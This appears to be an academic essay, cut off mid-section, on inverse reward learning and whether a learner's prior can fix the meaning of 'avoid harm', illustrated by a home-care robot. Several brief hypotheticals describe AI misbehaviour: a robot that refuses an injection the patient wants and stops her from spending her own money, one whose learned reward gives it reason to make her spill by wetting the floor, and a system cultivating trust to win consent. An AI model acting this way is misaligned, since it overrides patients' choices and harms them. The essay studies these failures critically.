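# Can a learner's prior fix the meaning of "avoid harm"? Indeterminate value terms in inverse reward learning

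## What must a learner work out when it is told to "avoid harm"?

Inverse reward learning is a family of methods in which an AI system infers its objective from evidence about what people want. The evidence can be their behaviour, the scores they give, their choices between two outcomes, or their instructions in ordinary language. Many objectives usually fit the same evidence, so the system also needs a way to rank them, and the usual candidate is a preference for simple ones. This preference works well in much of machine learning, but it is less clear whether it can settle what a word like "harm" means. That is a question for the philosophy of language and of law as much as for engineering.

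Suppose a care company puts a robot in an elderly patient's home and tells it to "avoid harm". The company is the *specifier*, the person or body that gives the system its objective. It also shows the robot three judged cases: knocking the patient over is harm, scalding her is harm, and pouring her a cup of tea is not. The robot must then decide what else it might do in the house would count as harm. A *reading* is one precise way of sorting all cases into those the word covers and those it does not. At least four readings fit the three cases the robot has seen.

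- (A) An action harms the patient if it injures her body.
- (B) An action harms her if it leaves her worse off than she would have been had the robot done nothing.
- (C) An action harms her if it sets back her interests without her consent.
- (D) Until a certain date some years off, the same as A. From that date on, the reverse: actions that injure her body are harmless and all others are harm.

A is a stipulation, the sort of rule an engineer with a pressure sensor might write. B has a long history in philosophy. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the comparison behind B as the predominant account of harm, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still builds on it. Both papers compare what the system did with a default action, which someone has to choose. *Counterfactual harm* suggests a placebo when the question is whether a drug did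 harm, and standard clinical policy when it is whether a doctor was negligent. So B is a template, and "had the robot done nothing" is one possible default.

C comes from the philosophy of criminal law. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) counts a setback to a person's interests as harm only if it also violates her rights, which excludes setbacks she agreed to. In *Harm*, Cohen (2018) defends a version of this definition for disputes about free speech. C uses only the part about consent, not the rest of the theory of rights. Unruh defends a different account in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, on which a person suffers harm if she is worse off or simply badly off.

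Nobody defends D. It is modeled on "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a given date and blue otherwise.

The first three readings come apart as soon as the robot leaves the judged cases.

| What the robot does | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives her an injection that she wants and that does her good | harm | not harm | not harm |
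| Shows her private letter to a neighbour | not harm | harm | harm |
| Sends away her money at her own request, leaving her worse off | not harm | harm | not harm |

The needle breaks her skin, which is all that matters under A. The letter does not injure her body, but it damages her privacy without her consent. The money separates B from C because she ends up poorer than she would have been, but at her own request. D agrees with A until the date arrives, after which the robot may scald her and must not pour the tea.

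A human carer would manage most of this without ever choosing an interpretation. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that autonomous systems need a formal definition because they lack the informal understanding that guides people. That description was fair in 2022 but is less so now, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) credits current language models with a remarkable ability to interpret instructions in natural language. But it also criticizes developers for writing principles such as "be helpful, harmless, and honest" with no internal structure to define helpfulness or relate it to harm. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that developers who aim at harmlessness implement it vaguely and inconsistently. Doing without language would not obviously avoid these problems either. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic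 Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that a system cannot robustly come to share people's values without linguistic communication, because the person who delegates a task and the system that carries it out start with different information.

### From the word to a number

Engineers describe the robot's situation by its *states*, the possible conditions in the house (kettle full, patient in bed), and its *actions*, what it can do in each state. A *reward function* is a rule that gives every state or action a number, and the system tries to make the total large over time. Reading A becomes a reward function that gives −1 to any action that injures the patient and 0 to any other, and the other readings become reward functions in the same way. A real robot would also need positive rewards, because under A, B or C alone, no action would score higher than standing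 still.

Inverse reward learning infers a reward function from evidence. When the evidence is behaviour, the method is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) emphasise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this method has two unknowns, the person's reward function and her *planner*. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. If the patient grabs a hot pan, she may want to burn her hand, or she may want her lunch and have misjudged how hot the pan is.

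The three judged cases seem to avoid this difficulty, but only because the robot takes the company's verdicts at face value. Doing so is a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what people want, or how rational they are, that nobody can infer from their behaviour. In the rest of the example, we let the robot make this assumption and examine how much it can then work out.

### What the prior does

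A *prior* is the set of weights a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the evidence. Bayes' rule turns these into *posterior* weights: multiply each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true, then rescale so that the results add up to one. When only two readings are in play the rescaling drops out, which leaves

posterior odds of A against B = (probability of the evidence on A ÷ probability of the evidence on B) × prior odds of A against B.

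All four readings give the company's three verdicts a probability of one, so the fraction in brackets is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The robot has therefore learned nothing that helps it choose among the four. The verdicts did rule out other readings, such as "anything involving hot water is harm", which gives the wrong verdict on the tea.

The choice among these hypotheses now depends on the prior. A *simplicity prior* gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions in a chosen language. Armstrong and Mindermann measure description length as the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the hypothesis, which depends on the programming language. A standard weight is 2 to the power of minus that length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose A takes 10 bits, B 12 and C 13, while D takes 40 because its description contains A plus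 a date and a reversal. These lengths are invented and unrealistically short, but adding a thousand bits to each would not change the result, because only the differences between them matter.

| Reading | Prior weight | Weight relative to C | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2⁻¹⁰ | 8 | 8/11, about 73% |
| B | 2⁻¹² | 2 | 2/11, about 18% |
| C | 2⁻¹³ | 1 | 1/11, about 9% |
| D | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻²⁷ | about 1 in 1.5 billion |

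The prior handles D exactly as its designers wanted. No number of cases judged by the company before the date can distinguish D from A, so only a prior can rule D out. A *naturalness prior*, which favours hypotheses stated in categories that mark real similarities (as green does and grue does not), would also rule it out.

But the same calculation also made A four times as probable as B and eight times as probable as C. In the test cases, the robot's probability of harm is therefore 8/11 for the injection, 3/11 for the letter (the combined share of B and C) and 2/11 for the money. If the robot follows the more probable verdict in each case, it withholds an injection the patient wants and does not count showing her letter to the neighbour as harm. The company never expressed a view on either. A more cautious robot, which refuses any action with more than a one-in-ten chance of being harm,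 refuses all three, so it won't let her spend her own money.

Few people would ask for a justification of the verdict against D, because nobody who says "harm" means anything like it. The ranking of A over B does need a justification, and there are two different kinds. The first is empirical. People who say "harm" may tend to mean something with a short description, which would make length evidence of what the company had in mind. That could be true, but someone would have to study what specifiers mean to find out, and a two-bit difference in a programming language is weak support for a policy on injections.

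The second kind of justification comes from *metasemantics*, the theory of what makes words mean what they mean, and doesn't depend on the company's state of mind. According to the metasemantic view called *reference magnetism*, a word's meaning depends partly on how natural the candidate meanings are, and not on use alone. If this view is right, a well-built prior reflects one of the things that fix the meaning, as well as the company's likely habits. It would still have to be the right prior, and nothing in the calculation shows that ten bits against twelve measures naturalness.

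The robot could ask. If the company answers that a wanted injection is not harm, A is ruled out, and B and C have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the company gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, A keeps a probability of about 12%. A second question, about the money, would then distinguish B from C. If the answer favours C, a dated twin of C replaces D, which was ruled out along with A, and again only the prior makes the twin improbable. C also raises further questions, such as whether a patient with dementia consents in the evening to what she agreed to at breakfast.

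### Unclear words and missing facts

Questions like that one can be hard to answer for several reasons. A word is *ambiguous* if it has separate meanings, like "bat". It is *vague* if it has borderline cases, as when bathwater turns the patient's skin slightly pink and it is unclear whether that counts as an injury. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a term has *open texture* if a case could arise for which neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Such a case arose for "mother" when it became possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child. In *moral disagreement*, people may agree about the facts but draw the line in different places for moral reasons. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain, and they model the dispute over whether this harms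 the patient as a dispute about the right default for comparison.

The split between A, B and C fits none of these perfectly. It is probably closest to what Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, calls multidimensionality, where it is open which features count towards whether a word applies and how much weight each one has. Bodily safety, welfare and consent all seem relevant to harm.

Whether the instruction has a correct reading matters more to a learner than which of these labels fits. Suppose the company's founder has thought hard about consent and would immediately reject A and B if the robot asked. Then the instruction meant C all along, and the robot's 73% for A is a mistake. This is *underdetermination*, where the evidence does not show which reading is right, though one may be. Now suppose an employee copied "avoid harm" from a competitor's brochure. Nobody at the company has considered a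 patient who gives her money away, the staff would disagree if someone raised it, and English speakers use "harm" both ways. If nothing about the specifier, the language or the world makes one reading right, this is *indeterminacy*.

The robot does the same arithmetic in both cases. In the founder's case, a prior that better fits how such people think would have put more weight on C and been right more often. In the brochure case, the robot can still compute 8/11 and act on it, but no prior can be more accurate than another because there is no correct answer for 8/11 to be the probability of.

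*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI in general. It argues that human values do not define a single, fixed target. Separately, it argues that a target may be hard to infer from behaviour even after people have decided what kind of target they want.

The distinction comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In his best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language call out "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits as a translation, but so does "undetached rabbit-part", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit-parts. Pointing and asking "is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't help, because the words the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*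 recounts Noam Chomsky's objection that this is ordinary underdetermination. Evidence doesn't settle which scientific theory is true either, Chomsky argued, and nobody concludes that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is different, because settling on a theory of nature settles all the facts there are and still leaves the choice between translations open.

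The inference from "no evidence could decide this" to "there is nothing to decide" therefore needs a premise about what meaning is. Quine's premise was that meaning includes nothing beyond what people's observable behaviour reveals. Anyone who thinks that natural categories help to fix meaning will reject that premise, and can keep looking for the right reading of "harm" even when the behavioural evidence cannot settle it.

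The brochure case can rest on a more modest claim than Quine's general thesis, which remains contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he himself came to call the version about whole sentences a "conjecture". Quine also thought that most statements about what a person believes are true or false because of facts about her nervous system, but that a few are not. His example was belief in the essential nobility of man, which can be hard to tell from lip service. In such cases, he thought, no test anyone could have carried out would have settled the matter. A company that copies "avoid harm" from a brochure may be in much the same position about gifts of money, while being perfectly definite about scalding.

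Cohen accepts something like this for "harm" itself. He thinks the word has undisputed cases and a somewhat indeterminate scope beyond them, and he welcomes this because it forces people to argue the hard cases by analogy with the easy ones. Epistemicists hold instead that vague words have sharp boundaries that speakers don't know, a view Égré calls controversial. If it held for "harm", the brochure case would be underdetermined rather than indeterminate, and a prior could in principle get it right.

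The robot should also act differently in the two situations. When it asks the founder about the money, it learns what the instruction already meant, but when it asks the company with the brochure, someone there has to make a decision, and the answer is a new instruction. If the robot relies on its prior instead of asking the company, it makes that decision for the company.

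## Can behaviour and a preference for simple explanations reveal the goal?

Under readings B and C, the robot needs some idea of what the patient cares about to tell whether an action left her worse off or set back her interests. Three verdicts about falls, scalding and tea provide very little evidence of that. The obvious remedy is to watch her. If she makes tea every afternoon and never opens the coffee, a robot that assumes people do what they want can conclude that she prefers tea.

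This is inverse reinforcement learning. Its theory starts from the generous assumptions that the person is rational and that the learner already knows her *policy*, the rule that gives her action in every state. The learner then looks for reward functions that make this policy *optimal*, meaning that no other policy would earn more reward over time.

### A rational patient

Far too many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls this problem degeneracy and treats it as a key issue for the method. The simplest example, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses to explain the problem, is a reward of zero everywhere. Under that reward, every policy is optimal, including the patient's. Ng and Russell proposed picking a reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the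 others. This rule excludes the zero reward but adds no evidence about what the patient values. Nothing in her afternoon behaviour shows that tea matters to her as much as the data allow.

Less silly alternatives are harder to get rid of. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that anyone can alter a reward function in the following way without altering which policies are optimal:

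R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state she starts from, a is her action and s′ is the state she ends up in. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Φ, the *potential*, can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The alteration is called *potential shaping*.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the kitchen has a potential of 10 and the living room has a potential of 0. Walking into the kitchen earns the patient an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Walking out one step later subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the round trip adds nothing. If she stays in the kitchen for good, she loses 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 at every later step, and after discounting those losses also add up to 9. Every plan that starts in the living room therefore keeps its old total. But someone who took R′ as a description of her preferences would think she loves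 entering the kitchen and hates being there.

Whether that ambiguity matters depends on how the robot will use the inferred reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A source of data leaves two reward functions ambiguous if both would generate exactly the same data, even in unlimited amounts. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if both functions would also produce the same result there. They prove that most of the sources they study suffice for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, so a robot that only has to plan for the patient in this house can ignore potential shaping.

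One exception is a set of error-free rankings, which show that one outcome is better than another but not by how much. The robot needs to know how much when outcomes are uncertain. A person who makes more mistakes when two options are close is more informative, because her error rate reveals the size of the gap, but only if her errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can give an action different values once the house changes. Suppose the patient carries her own cup to the table, and it arrives nine times in ten and spills the tenth time. A reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for spilling gives this action an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. So does a reward of 0 for arriving and 8 for spilling, so we cannot tell from her behaviour which one she has. Now suppose she becomes unsteady and spills half the time. Carrying the cup is worth 0 on the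 first reward function and 4 on the second, and a robot that had learned the second would have a reason to make her spill more often, for example by wetting the floor. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data leave this kind of ambiguity, the learned reward can take any value for actions whose consequences have changed. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome as well as with the state and the action.

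More data from the same house will not fix this. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour in one environment, however rich the data, determines rewards only up to a potential, even when they depend only on the state and the action. Data from different houses does help. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that watching the same person in environments with sufficiently different dynamics guarantees that the learned reward transfers, even if part of it remains unidentified.

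Researchers studying games have similarly lowered their aims. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to someone else's strategy. Her responses to one strategy reveal only the average reward of each of her options against it, up to a constant. The paper therefore looks for a reward function that would produce nearly the same responses as the true one, but a single fixed pair of strategies may not be enough even for that.

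### A patient of unknown rationality

All of this assumes that the patient is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption, but they give the learner perfect knowledge of her policy, so it could learn nothing more by watching her for longer. They write her planner and her reward function as a pair (p, R), where p takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The learner has to infer R from π.

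Behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goal. Let π be the person's policy, R any reward function, and p the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Then p(R) = π, so R is compatible with everything the person does.

A case with one state and two actions shows how little the learner gains from observing behaviour. The patient is standing in front of a hot pan with her lunch in it. She can grab it or wait, and she grabs it. Allow three reward functions: grabbing is worth 1, 0 or −1, and waiting is always worth 0. A planner assigns an action to each reward function, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 pairs of a planner and a reward function. For each reward function, exactly four of the eight planners return "grab", so seeing her grab the pan eliminates half of the pairs and leaves four for each reward function. A learner that began with equal weights on all 24 pairs therefore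 still gives each reward function a probability of 1/3, as it did before she moved.

Three of the surviving pairs play a special part in the argument.

| Planner | Reward for grabbing | What she wants, on this account | How the robot would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: grabs the pan whatever the reward | 0 | nothing | no reason to do anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | to grab the hot pan | hand it to her |
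| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | to leave it alone | keep it away from her |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. In a larger world, the greedy planner is paired with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the anti-greedy planner is paired with the negative of that function. Both reward functions only restate her policy. In the example, the anti-greedy pair has a sensible reward function, since she would presumably rather not burn her hand. But a sensible planner would have her misjudge hot pans and get most other things right, whereas the anti-greedy planner has her do the worst thing available in every situation.

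Hedging cannot protect the robot either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier proof that, whatever policy the robot follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

### Adding a simplicity prior

Giving the learner a simplicity prior usually removes results of this kind. A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, and one might expect a preference for short descriptions to rule it out.

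Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it survives. Take any compatible pair, sensible or not. A short program can apply p to R and obtain π. Another short program can turn π into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by writing a reward function that pays 1 whenever an action matches π and adding an instruction to take the best-paid action. So a description of any compatible pair becomes a description of a degenerate one at the price of a few extra instructions. If these take at most c bits, then

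length of each degenerate pair ≤ length of the shortest compatible pair + c.

A similar argument covers the sign of the reward. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If (p, R) is the right pair, (−p, −R) therefore predicts the same behaviour but has the opposite goal. Reversing a pair takes only a few bits, and reversing it again restores the original, so the two descriptions differ in length by at most a few bits, and the wrong one might even be shorter.

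| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any observed policy, given some planner | proved |
| The three degenerate pairs fit any observed policy | proved |
| Each degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest compatible pair | proved, but c is small only in a "reasonable" language |
| (p, R) and (−p, −R) are within c bits of each other | proved, with the same condition |
| The pair that people would endorse is clearly longer than the shortest | conjecture |

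A language is "reasonable" here if short programs in it can express operations such as applying a planner or flipping a sign. This condition matters because someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest code.

Even in a reasonable language, the proofs show only that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair, and a gap of c bits can be a large difference in probability. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, a pair that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as probable. If c is 20, the sensible pair could be that much more probable than a degenerate one, provided that the sensible pair is the shortest. The claim that a simplicity prior would pick a degenerate pair therefore depends on the conjecture.

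Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture mainly by arguing that a sensible pair has to specify a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to get such details right. Judgements about which choices are mistakes also vary between people and between cultures, and one person's assessment of her own values can change with the order of the questions. Settling on one set of judgements takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Finally, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour, although people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years.

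Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. If the prior also counts running time, the indifferent pair is still about as simple as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would still allow a pair that uses one degenerate solution in half of all situations and another in the rest.

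### Physics, brains and the structure of values

One can accept everything that Armstrong and Mindermann prove and still reject the conjecture. Their arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program that reproduces the patient's behaviour. If her brain contains something like goals and something like a planner, that shortest program may use both. Every degenerate pair would then have to include the same program plus a wrapper, so the sensible pair would be the shortest and Occam's razor would find it.

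Physics looks similar. Someone could describe the whole history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide to the laws of nature.

This objection to the conjecture seems right, because nobody has shown that the sensible pair is longer. The comparison with physics is weaker. Physicists can often run an experiment when two theories disagree, whereas here the learner's predictions are already perfect and the problem remains. A redundant double negation in a physical theory is also harmless, because physicists use the theory as a whole. The robot discards p and maximises R alone, so a reversed sign would be disastrous.

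The degenerate pairs also need almost no information to describe her mistakes, because the first two imply that she never makes any and the third implies that she makes the worst one possible at every step. A sensible pair sorts thousands of choices into mistakes and preferences. Depending on how brains work, the mechanism that produces her behaviour may already determine this sorting, in which case the sorting adds no bits. If it doesn't, the sensible pair is longer than a degenerate one.

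Even in the favourable case, the razor needs a normative assumption. The shortest program for a brain may have many interacting parts, and someone would have to decide which the robot should serve and which it should correct for. The reply assumes that whatever works like a goal in that program is what the patient wants. *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes attributing preferences to people to predict them from attributing preferences to satisfy them. A description that predicts people very well could still be the wrong guide to satisfying their preferences.

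Simplicity does seem to reveal motives in everyday life, but we also assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. If a neighbour brings the patient flowers only when her family is visiting, "he wants to look kind" is simpler than "he wants to be kind but keeps forgetting on other days". Both explanations rely on that assumption. Without it, he might want to look unkind and be very bad at it.

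Looking inside the brain would add evidence that behaviour leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker that only four tens can beat, while her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. These opposite goals produce the same move through different programs. One calls if the cards give her more than an even chance of winning, and the other calls if Bob's manner gives her less than an even chance.

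Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice it was, as long as they could tell that the quantity labelled "probability of winning" really was that. Brain states have no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to assume a theory of what they represent. The neuroscientist would also have to assume that the process aims at something Alice wants and isn't a compulsion she would be glad to lose. These are smaller assumptions than that Alice is rational, and experiments can at least partly test the first.

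A different hope comes from the way people's values hang together. As de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out, it is easy to predict that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom without ever having seen him near one. Scorpions threaten his health, and he almost certainly values that. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

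V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

He illustrates this with Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her and no flu 0, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 40% to 10% (the numbers are invented). Her expected value rises from −4 to −1, so being vaccinated is worth 3 to her even if she places no value on the injection itself. We can also infer from her getting the vaccine that she wants to avoid flu.

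This would help a robot a lot in situations nobody has demonstrated, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. Every step assumes that people choose what serves their ends, given their beliefs. If we assume instead that people choose what defeats their ends, Miriam's trip to the clinic shows that she wants flu. De Font-Reaulx openly assumes instrumental rationality, and he thinks neuroscience supports it. He leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if she wants to only because she wrongly believes it is harmless.

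The chain of reasons also has to end in things people value for their own sake, which cannot be derived from further reasons. This is a problem for "harm" because some judgements of harm depend on those values. The robot could work out that the patient would hate a scorpion. But whether sending her money away at her request sets back her interests depends on how much she values deciding for herself compared with being comfortable, and there may be nothing more basic to derive that from.

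### When the assumption is slightly wrong

People constantly work out each other's goals, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that humans share normative assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. A robot's designer has to build such assumptions in deliberately. A common choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, which assumes that people usually pick the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. For a single choice, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(βR(a)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes.

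This gives a definite but bad answer about the hot pan. With β = 1, if the patient grabs the pan three times in four, the learner infers that grabbing is worth ln 3 (about 1.1) more than waiting. If she grabs it 99 times in a hundred, the inferred gap is about 4.6. The more reliably she misjudges the heat, the more value the learner assigns to grabbing the pan.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how large such errors can get. Their measure of the distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order. If people are Boltzmann-rational, a learner that assumes so ends up at distance zero from the true reward function. Their analysis suggests that if the model of behaviour is even slightly wrong, the error in the reward function can be very large. *Inverse Reinforcement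 Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that a wrong behavioural model still implies a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own, so a method can settle on an answer whether or not its model is right.

Some recent work tries to assume less about the agent being observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, which suits a patient who is still learning how she likes to use a new walking frame. It also assumes less about the person than an earlier model, which took the human to be either noisily optimal or a greedy learner. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* treats an agent's beliefs about how the world works as another unknown, and examines which actions remain possible given what the agent's behaviour leaves undetermined.

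### From what she wants to what the robot ought to do

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) uses the same claim to argue against optimising AI systems towards any formal statement of human values, whether a reward function or a list of principles.

The comparison with Hume conflates two steps. De Font-Reaulx treats a person's values as facts about her psychology, and on that view, inferring the patient's values from her behaviour means inferring one kind of fact from another. The theorem shows that behaviour alone is not enough evidence for that inference. Hume's claim concerns the step from what she wants to what the robot ought to do, and even a complete understanding of her brain would not be enough for that step.

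Spizzirri notes that a person's choice might reflect an ethical commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding of the options, and he holds that no amount of further behavioural data could settle which. That seems too strong for whims and misunderstandings, at least if the learner makes ordinary assumptions about people, because the learner could explain the options and offer the choice again next week. His claim is more convincing when applied to whether the person *ought* to have made that choice. The company has already given the robot a premise about what ought to happen by telling it to avoid harm, but the meaning of that premise remains unclear.

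In his second argument, Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty and mercy share no common scale. A reward function ranks any two outcomes. If nothing ranks the patient's comfort against control over her own money, then no reward function describes her completely, and a learner that keeps reducing its uncertainty is approaching something that doesn't exist. That would be indeterminacy, not underdetermination, and it could arise even for a founder who had thought hard about consent. Spizzirri accepts that a system can keep track of several incomparable options, but he objects that having to pick one when it acts introduces an arbitrary weighting. The objection is weaker if the company chooses the weighting openly and the robot treats it as a decision.

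He also argues that AI systems change the world in ways that make the concepts they learned, such as consent, outdated. A system may cultivate a user's trust because trusting users are easier to assist, and the user may then agree to things she would otherwise have refused. A robot that follows reading C would record her agreement and detect no harm. Spizzirri concludes that these problems limit what specified values can achieve, though he thinks such methods remain useful within that limit. He prefers systems whose values develop through interaction, but he concedes that someone would still have to specify the environment they develop in and the criteria for success.

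## How much does putting the goal into words narrow it?

After watching the patient, the robot still has too many possible goals. The company can also tell it the goal, either as a reward function or in a sentence such as "avoid harm". If the robot treats that statement as final, it will act on any mistakes or omissions in it. It could instead treat the statement as evidence of what the company wanted.

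### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) works out this second approach for rewards written as numbers. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours quick routes and discourages driving on grass. Then the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

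What Alice wrote is the *proxy* reward, and what she wanted is the *true* reward. The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour, as measured by the true reward, in the environment they had in mind. As a formula,

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true reward that the robot would collect on average in the training environment if it followed the proxy. A higher β means a more competent designer. To get a probability, the robot divides exp(βV) by the sum of the same quantity over every proxy Alice could have written. Without this step, a true reward that pays generously for everything would seem to explain any proxy well. Bayes' rule then combines this probability with the robot's prior over true rewards, as it did for the readings.

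Suppose the care company tests its robot in a demonstration flat that contains a kettle but no letters. It can write a reward that makes the robot carry the kettle slowly or one that makes it hurry, and it writes the slow one. With β = 2 and equal priors on three candidates for the true reward, the calculation looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the company might really want | V if slow | V if hurried | P(it writes the slow reward) | Posterior |
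|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Safety, and no showing of letters | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Speed | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 6% |

The company's choice is good evidence against speed, but it doesn't distinguish between the first two candidates. The written reward has no penalty for showing letters, but this isn't evidence that showing them is fine, because in a flat without letters a penalty would not have changed what the robot did. A literal robot would still conclude that showing them is fine, whereas this one remains uncertain about the things the company had no occasion to consider.

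Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In a harder version, it received only 50 raw numbers for each square, with no category for lava. Robots that inferred a range of possible true rewards and planned cautiously drove into lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into the familiar terrains, because it could mistake lava for the target.

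This tested the inference and the planning, but not the assumption about designers. The researchers drew the rewards at random in the simple version and set them by hand in the harder one, and they left studies with human designers for later.

To plan cautiously, the robot draws several rewards from its posterior, scores each possible route under all of them, and takes the route whose worst score is highest. In the researchers' trials, taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable than taking it once for the whole route. The robot also needs a reference point, since rewards are only meaningful relative to something. If it compares everything with staying where it is, it will tend to stay there whenever it is unsure. Comparing with typical behaviour from training worked best in these trials, though the researchers expected the right choice to vary. Reading B raised a similar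 problem, because someone had to choose the default action.

Caution also has a drawback, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that avoids unfamiliar things avoids lava, but it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. If the care robot plans for the worst case across readings A, B and C, it refuses the injection, the letter and the money, as it did under the one-in-ten rule.

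Caution can't replace the prior either, because the prior is still the only thing that rules out reading D. If the robot includes D among the rewards it plans for, then after D's date every action is harm under either A or D, so scalding the patient and pouring her tea have the same worst-case score.

Follow-up work still depends on the prior. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats all of them as observations of one true reward. For the care company, this would mean a second demonstration flat with letters in it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes almost nothing about the possible true rewards except that the learner has a prior over them and can approximately update it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still distinguishes the proxy reward from the true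 reward, and also treats the true reward as unknown and too complex to write down exactly, but its agent optimises the proxy.

### Why this word and not another?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method with the way people interpret each other. If someone tells us that some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all of them are, although the sentence would be true if they were. We assume that a speaker who meant "all" would have said "all". Interpreting words by considering why the speaker chose them over others is called *pragmatic inference*.

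The Rational Speech Acts framework, a model from cognitive science, turns this into a calculation. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) describes it in three steps. A literal listener gives equal probability to every meaning that fits the words. A speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the intended meaning. A pragmatic listener then infers which meaning would have made the speaker likely to choose those words.

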